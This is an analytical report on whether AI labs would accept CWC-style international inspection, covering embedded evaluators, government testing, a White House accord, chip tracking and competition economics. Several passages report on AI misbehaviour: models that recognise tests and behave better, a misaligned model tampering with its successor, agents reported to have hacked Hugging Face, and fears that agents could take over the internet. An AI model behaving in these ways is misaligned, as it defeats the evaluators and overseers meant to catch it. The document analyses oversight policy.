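AI companies have gone further with their own government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on testing models before release. Amazon and Meta were not part of that announcement.

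The tests focus on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Officials give the model questions and tasks, and sometimes test a version with weaker safeguards. They do not need to enter a data center, count chips or read research plans. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can stop taking part.

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also let a foreign government run such tests. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested their models before release, partly in joint exercises with its American counterpart. No other voluntary arrangement comes as close to foreign inspection, but Britain is a close ally of the United States, and its testers examined models, not the companies' premises. European Union law lets EU officials examine general-purpose models on the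 European market without the developer's consent.

Testing a finished model can miss serious problems, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might do damage, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how its staff respond to warning signs, and nobody can learn either from the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

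Apollo's main example is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test a model. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument, and two labs soon accepted at least part of it.

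### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He argued for this partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if as badly misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. He expected that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

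His plan had three steps. Frontier labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step at once, without waiting for other labs.

The outside evaluators' job is to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

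This is much deeper access than CWC inspectors get. Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to stay permanently, rather than visit for a few days every few years, and to look at how the company makes its most valuable product. An AI lab can evidently tolerate outsiders near its secrets if it trusts them.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The two are similar in their daily access, but a bank cannot send its regulator's staff away. An outside group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. A future chief executive could withdraw that permission, although doing so would look bad.

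Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from choosing the most lenient one. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

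The evaluators had begun work by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed requiring such evaluators by law, as one of five principles for legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer end its evaluators' access at will and would be accepting compulsory inspection, though under domestic law.

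Amodei is much more tentative about the international step. In September he wrote that Anthropic was committing "now" to the first step, embedded evaluators in its own offices. The third step, as he summarised it, is advice that the United States and other democratic governments "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. According to Nolan, he suggested that governments start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

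In November he described the third step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He welcomed an incident-reporting hotline that the White House had set up with China. Such a hotline lets governments warn each other about accidents, but not check what each other's companies are doing.

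These positions are compatible with a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections while they were rivals. But someone who worries that China might overtake American labs has a reason to be careful about which inspectors enter those labs. Anthropic's offer to evaluators it trusts is therefore only weak evidence that it would admit a team with Chinese members.

### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

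Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Musk expressed general approval, but Altman went further and pledged on the same day that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

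Ten days later, OpenAI began to set conditions, publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One condition was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They do rather different jobs:

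- Apollo is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access".
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
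- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

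Depending on the assessment, these groups may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Chemical inspectors never see the equivalent of some of this material. But each group sees only what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, and at least two of the pilots end within months.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are a kind of managed access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

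The right to report a refusal is valuable because readers can then see where the assessment is incomplete. But if OpenAI turns down one of Apollo's requests, it risks embarrassment, a much weaker consequence than the prosecution that can follow an "uncertainty" in an OPCW report in Britain.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had described. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced, but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a weaker promise it had made at the White House in late September.

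OpenAI may still widen access after the pilot, but in only two months its open-ended promise became limited assignments with organisations it had chosen. Executives' supportive statements about an international agency deserve similar caution, because the details of access would be much harder to agree with inspectors the company had not picked.

### The White House accord

More companies have backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence than the embedded evaluator schemes, but the accord commits them to less. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman had co-written OpenAI's call for an international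 agency three years earlier.

The text fills about a page. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
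3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and oversees the repairs.

Only the third layer involves an outsider, and the company hires that outsider. This is more like a financial audit than an OPCW inspection. A good, strict auditor may well uncover problems, but the arrangement gives foreign governments no way to check what the company is doing.

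The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

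The companies had a large part in writing it. In *‘This is a start’*, Stan (2026) draws on reports by Semafor and Politico and says that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch at the White House, and Huang helped to gather support. Chemical companies had also helped to write the rules for their own inspection, but they were negotiating with governments that wanted checks that would satisfy one another. Zuckerberg needed agreement from other companies and from a president who opposed new AI rules.

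Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. It is a notable one for Meta, which was missing from CAISI's May announcement. But the accord is an agreement to hire an auditor, so it is little evidence of how Meta would respond to inspectors it could not choose.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch. This does not mean the companies reject outside checks, since Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May and both joined the Seoul commitments. The missing signatures still matter because these two cloud providers own many of the data centers that international inspectors would want to visit.

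The accord originally had no timetable. In early December, the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. SpaceX appears in the list in place of xAI, which it now owns.

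The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. How much the auditors see will depend on the contracts' terms on access and publication. Critics were disappointed with OpenAI's pilot on both points.

### Nvidia and the tracking of chips

Nvidia also signed the accord, but the four layers of control cover frontier models, not the sales records or chip features that inspectors might ask Nvidia for.

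Nvidia has opposed remote controls on its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not contain a hidden means of disabling them. In his view, any such feature would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Some American lawmakers wanted chips to report their location, to make smuggling harder. Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in chips it sold in China. Nvidia therefore had reason to reassure its customers, but the security concern is also real.

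Nvidia has been more flexible about location tracking. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was developing software that data center operators could use to monitor the condition and location of their chips. Operators would choose whether to install it, and it would not enable Nvidia to switch the chips off.

Optional software would not be enough for a treaty, because an operator hiding chips would not install it. Inspectors would need mandatory reporting and some way to detect tampering. Nvidia's position does not rule out a chip count, however. The company objects most strongly to outside control over chips it has already sold, and inspectors can count chips without being able to disable them.

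### What employees have asked for

Many employees of these companies want their government to prepare for international limits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), though the think tank IFP puts the number at over 1,300. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace.

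Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. But the statement says that its signers' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. The chief scientists' signatures therefore do not commit OpenAI or Meta to anything, although they suggest that international coordination has senior support at both companies.

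Anthropic announced its support for the petition as a company. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it cited its own research on AI that improves AI.

The signatories ask only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. They do not mention inspectors or say who should have access to a lab, so an employee could sign and still oppose letting foreign officials read the company's code. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

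IFP's recommendations are closer to an inspection treaty. IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. AI companies could help, much as chemical companies did in the 1980s, by letting the institutes try out methods at a working data center or lab.

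## The case that firms would accept inspection to win public trust and keep their markets

An AI company might accept international inspectors because it needs the public's goodwill. Business writers call this goodwill a "social license", the informal approval a company needs, on top of its legal permits, to build and sell without constant opposition. Chemical companies had largely lost theirs after Agent Orange and Bhopal. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

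1. Public distrust threatens AI companies' profits.
2. The companies' own assurances no longer calm that distrust.
3. Independent inspection would restore trust.
4. The gain to the company would exceed the cost of being inspected.

A company that believed all four claims might campaign for a treaty. If it doubted any of them, it would need another reason to do more than the law requires.

### Whether distrust costs AI companies money

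In a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published by the polling centre AP-NORC. Even among Republicans, whose president opposes a slowdown, 54 per cent said "too quickly". In a Fox News poll that May, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

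But people can dislike an industry and still buy from it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put favourable views of AI at 46 per cent in early October, up from 42 a month earlier, and unfavourable views at 45 per cent, down from 51. More people used AI every week than viewed it favourably. Gallup (2026) found attitudes cooling over a longer period, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Even so, AI is far more popular than the chemical industry was in the years after Bhopal.

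Opposition to data centers is a more direct threat, because a lab's revenue depends on how much computing it can get. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In a Gallup survey that May, 70 per cent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area. Before Anthropic's share sale, investors repeatedly asked its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, how slower data center construction might affect the company, according to 杨's *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, a Chinese article based on CNBC's reporting.

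Lawsuits could also become expensive. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen asked a court to block five companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A court order to stop would hurt the companies much more than damages would, but it is probably much less likely.

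Investors have seemed less worried. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its first public share sale, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. The higher-than-expected price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares rose 17% on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

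Distrust therefore threatens profits mainly where a company needs permission from a county to build, from a legislature to operate or from a court to continue. There is little sign so far that distrust is driving away customers or shareholders.

### Whether the companies' own assurances are enough

The Center for AI Safety's campaign specifically targeted Anthropic's assurances. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies with the movement to accelerate AI. People who want opposite policies evidently share a distrust of Anthropic. But the signatories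 do not ask for inspectors, and some of them would probably oppose a treaty.

Anthropic's frankness about the risks of its technology has made the public harder to reassure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors in its share sale filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI has a different problem because it has dropped safety projects before. It announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year, according to Ough (2026) in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*.

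Some public officials also want more than promises. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to postpone its IPO until it had resolved concerns about safety and governance, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion and warned that a catastrophic accident could lower the share price, as 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reported. He spoke on 16 October, the day after Anthropic announced that the outside evaluator METR would have employee-level access, which apparently did not satisfy him. But he had little leverage, since the city's stake in Anthropic was under $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, and the IPO went ahead.

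The public also seems to want outside checks. A Public Citizen compilation includes a 2025 poll in which 72 per cent of American adults said independent experts should test AI products for safety. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter rules and chose which polls to include, but the companies' behaviour also suggests that the public wants these checks. They would hardly have invited evaluators or promised to hire auditors if they thought people simply believed them.

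### Which complaints inspection would answer

Inspection can restore trust only if it addresses what worries people, but much of the anger at AI companies has little to do with anything an international inspector would check.

| Complaint | Who has raised it | Would CWC-style inspection answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills, water use and air pollution | Opponents of local data centers | No |
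| Lost jobs | Workers; about eight in ten adults want the government to protect them | No |
| Chatbots that harm users, including children | State attorneys general and private plaintiffs | Hardly; testing the product would do more |
| AI that develops too fast | 64 per cent of adults | Only if the treaty also limits development |
| AI that escapes human control | About eight in ten adults want the government to prevent this | Partly, if inspectors can see how labs train and monitor models |

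The mismatch is clearest with data centers, where the complaint that has lost the industry the most votes is about electricity bills and water use. An inspector might read a site's power meter to work out how much computing it does, but this would not lower the neighbours' bills or save any water. A company that wants to win over a county would do better to pay for its own power supply.

Inspection is much better suited to worries about human control, which are widespread. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many Americans want the government to prioritise human control of AI as want it to protect workers. But inspectors would learn little from counting chips about whether a model might escape. They would need to see how a lab trains and monitors its models, which includes some of its most valuable secrets.

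Inspectors might also find something alarming. Anthropic's evaluators may publish their main findings, and an honest report could easily lower trust in the short run. Drug makers feared similar damage to their reputations. Inspection helps a careful company more than a careless one, so a company's willingness to accept it depends partly on what it expects inspectors to find.

None of these polls included a question about international inspectors. Only 31 per cent of Americans approve of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 per cent say neither party can be trusted to do a good job with it. Many people might therefore welcome a check from outside the American government, but they might equally be suspicious of foreign officials.

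### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a company can profit from being more careful than its rivals and can push them to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". In the second part of his essay on pacing, he explains this mainly through recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because it has adopted some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to coordinate it.

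Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to get others to follow its example, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He concedes that Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing these effects, and says it has given up revenue and some of its lead to keep to its mission.

The embedded evaluators fit his account fairly well. Altman and Musk supported the idea within hours, and OpenAI had signed up its own assessors about two months later. But that week there were also loud calls for the government to step in, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning about human extinction. Ough suggests the plan might last because it could keep legislators "off the labs' backs". So OpenAI could have been responding to Washington as much as to job candidates.

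Critics think commercial motives come first. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that his worries did not lead him to delay the share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* recognises the same appeal to staff, customers and investors that Amodei describes, but treats it as marketing. Amodei and his critics could both be right, since a practice can improve safety and also help recruitment. The main weakness of the case is that its evidence consists mostly of Amodei's own recollections of hiring.

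The argument is also harder to extend to a treaty. A lab can adopt an embedded evaluator on its own and challenge its rivals to do the same, but there is no international inspectorate for it to admit. At most it could volunteer for trial inspections, as chemical companies did in the 1980s. A trial would be a good test of Amodei's theory, because the lab could see whether recruits and customers cared.

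### Who would reward an inspected company

Investors are the easiest group to check because share prices are public. Anthropic had embedded evaluators in place before its record sale, so they at least did not put investors off. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), before any lab had offered evaluators such access. Investors seem to have paid for growth in both cases. Some raised governance concerns before Anthropic's sale (Johnson, *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, 2026), but there were clearly plenty of other buyers.

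Business customers may give firms a stronger reason to accept inspection. A Morningstar analyst said in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic has to maintain both trust and performance to win large contracts in finance and health care. Banks and hospitals are regulated themselves and might prefer a supplier that someone has inspected. However, a bank mostly wants to know that a model is reliable and keeps its data private, which an ordinary security audit can check. There is no clear evidence yet that customers pay more for a model because outsiders have examined how the lab trained it.

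Insurers could charge inspected labs lower premiums, much as they do for factories with good fire protection. They would need to know roughly how much inspection reduces the risk, but frontier AI has no long record of accidents from which to estimate this. No insurer appears to have announced such a discount for a frontier lab.

Foreign governments could give AI companies the strongest incentive to accept inspection by making it a condition for selling in their markets. American chemical companies supported the CWC partly because they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined. No treaty ties market access to inspection for AI companies, so a company that accepted inspectors today would gain no extra right to sell anywhere.

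A company's own government might punish it for taking a strong position on safety. Anthropic warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The warning was about its political advocacy, and companies list many unlikely events in IPO filings. But a lab that campaigned for an inspection treaty against the president's wishes would be taking the same kind of risk.

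### Whether a voluntary audit would do as well

A company that wants goodwill can hire an auditor on terms it negotiates, as the six companies in the White House accord have promised to do. If the public, customers and investors cannot tell a hired auditor from an international inspector, or do not care about the difference, a company would be foolish to accept the more burdensome international inspection.

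A rough calculation shows why this objection is strong. Suppose that inspection would reduce by one percentage point the chance of a scandal that halved the value of a $1.5 trillion company. That would be worth $7.5 billion to shareholders, far more than it costs to host a few inspectors. But the company can always choose a voluntary audit instead. If an audit achieved nine-tenths of the same reduction, inspection would add only $750 million, which the company would have to weigh against the risk of losing its secrets. Apart from the valuation, these numbers are invented.

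Supporters of inspection reply that people will not trust an auditor whom the company picks. Karpf compares Anthropic's evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001 because of fraud. He argues that the evaluators will have a reason to be lenient if Anthropic's investors pay them well, and will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its staff at the next desk earn. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

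These weaknesses are serious, but they do not necessarily require international inspection. Congress could make outside evaluation compulsory, fund the evaluators through a levy on the industry and restrict them from moving to labs they had examined. This would make them more independent without admitting anyone from a rival country. Amodei's proposal for compulsory evaluators goes some way towards this. An international team adds credibility mainly with people who distrust the American government as well as the company, such as foreign customers and other states. A lab that sells mostly to Americans therefore has little reason to accept one.

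### What would change the calculation

A serious accident at an AI lab whose hired auditor had found nothing wrong would do the most to discredit voluntary audits. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public board to inspect accounting firms. AI companies would likewise probably face national inspectors first, and international ones only if the accident had harmed other countries or foreign governments no longer trusted American checks.

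Companies would also have a strong reason to accept inspection if a large group of countries refused to buy AI services or supply chips without it. The sales at risk would have to be large. The CWC put only a small share of American chemical exports at risk, but that was enough to persuade companies because they did not expect inspectors to take much of value.

A lab might also offer to let inspectors verify a limit on frontier development if a court or legislature seriously threatened to halt it. This became somewhat more plausible in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Officials in five Democratic-led states then pressed Anthropic to reconcile its warnings about catastrophe with its share sale, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). But the party has no complete AI programme, and a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority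 in each house to become law.

Any of these events would have more effect if the public blamed the whole industry. Chemical companies had a reason to act together because people could not tell them apart. AI companies are not yet in that position. The states are suing OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety has singled out Anthropic, so other companies can still hope to avoid the damage.

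## The case that leading firms would accept inspection because it burdens their rivals

A company that expects little public credit for admitting inspectors might still want them if the visits hurt its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to ruin smaller ones and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs gives up no profit in the meantime, and it gains even if the rivals survive, because firms with higher costs sell less. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

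### When a costly rule pays

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms that follow it. The dominant firm gains from a rule if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its own average cost. They work out the price rise like this:

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

In this example, m is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and s measures how sharply small firms expand when it does. If m is 0.6, d is 1 and s is 2, each extra dollar in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) lets the dominant firm charge 44 cents more. If customers can easily go elsewhere, so that d is 4, it can charge only 17 cents more.

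A fixed yearly inspection bill, by contrast, does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it raises the price only if it drives some small firms out of business or discourages new ones from starting. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. In it, a "unit" is a fixed amount of AI output that sells for $10, and inspection costs each lab $20 million a year.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
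|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 2 billion | 20 million |
| Cost per unit before inspection | $9.00 | $9.50 |
| Yearly profit before inspection | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Inspection cost per unit | 1 cent | $1 |
| Yearly profit with inspection, price still $10 | $1.98 billion | Loss of $10 million |
| Yearly profit if small labs close and the price rises to $10.05 | $2.08 billion | None |

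The large lab pays as much for inspection as the small one, but it ends up $80 million a year better off if small labs close and the price rises. If they stay open and the price does not change, the large lab loses the $20 million it spent on inspection.

Inspection costs would be only partly fixed. Every company would need someone who understands the rules and fills in the forms, however little it sells. But the number of visits would depend on how many sites a company has and how complicated they are, so a hyperscaler with dozens of data centers would probably be inspected far more often than a neocloud with one.

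### Small chemical companies under the CWC

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting rules to be "proportionately more onerous" for small chemical companies. Large ones already had staff for this kind of work. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, some 1,700 people spent most of their time collecting data for regulators. The largest companies expected no significant increase in staff or compliance costs.

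The United States also had about 230 custom manufacturers, which made chemicals in small batches to order. They generally had fewer than 100 employees and annual sales below $40 million. The treaty required companies to forecast their production for the coming year and to report any significant change five days in advance. Custom manufacturers often could not predict their orders, so they would have to amend their forecasts repeatedly.

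These burdens were unequal but small. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection put the cost of its preparations at $10,000, or 0.025 per cent of its $40 million in annual sales. Industry representatives doubted the figure because real visits by foreign inspectors would follow different procedures. The Defense Department's highest estimates were $200,000 to $500,000 per site, but these were for large, complex plants with highly proprietary or classified defence work, and OTA thought even those estimates might be exaggerated. Costs of this size seem unlikely to drive many small manufacturers out of business.

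Large chemical companies wanted all member countries to share the costs of inspection fairly, so that the treaty would not weaken American firms against their competitors abroad. But a company that asks for equal burdens is mostly protecting itself. To profit in the way Salop and Scheffman describe, it would need inspection to burden its rivals more than itself.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a better-known example of a company that may have used a treaty against its competitors. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted most regulation for over a decade, then endorsed an international limit in 1986. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required a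 50 per cent cut in CFCs.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit was a large part of why DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. DuPont and other American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market when the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, while European producers went on selling them. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, but customers would not pay that while the old chemicals were available. Making the substitutes also took advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large producers gained as a group and that small ones, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

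DuPont said it gave up CFCs because of the scientific evidence. Its own scientists modelled the atmosphere in 1986 and found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont's management decided to stop making CFCs altogether, and an executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had turned towards substitutes two years earlier.

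Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects a stronger version of the profit story, in which DuPont secretly perfected a substitute before it backed the treaty. He told the environmental magazine Grist (2011) that DuPont had stopped its research around 1980 and had nothing new to report in 1986. He traces the rumour to a 1993 paper whose authors believed what executives at ICI, a British competitor, told them in interviews. He does not name the paper, but his description fits one that Maxwell co-wrote.

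Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the rumour by counting patents and scientific articles that mention 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not growing. If companies had been hiding inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the protocol. Instead, patents rose gradually over the following years.

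That evidence makes a secret breakthrough unlikely, but DuPont did not need one to expect an advantage. It had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986 (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Small producers did not have such budgets. DuPont also feared that the United States would impose strict limits unilaterally, which would again have left European rivals free to sell CFCs. The science and the threat of domestic regulation probably persuaded DuPont to accept some limit, and its strength in research probably made a worldwide limit more attractive.

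The advantage was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies either switched to water-based solutions for cleaning their circuit boards or stopped cleaning them.

Under the ozone treaty, DuPont could sell a new and more expensive product once governments restricted the old one. An inspected AI lab would still be selling the same model, so it would gain a similar advantage only if customers came to prefer inspected models.

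### The framework that small labs could not read

Some smaller AI companies already fear that government review of AI models will put them at a disadvantage. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. On 4 August the administration discussed the result at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but it did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies attended. Smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved".

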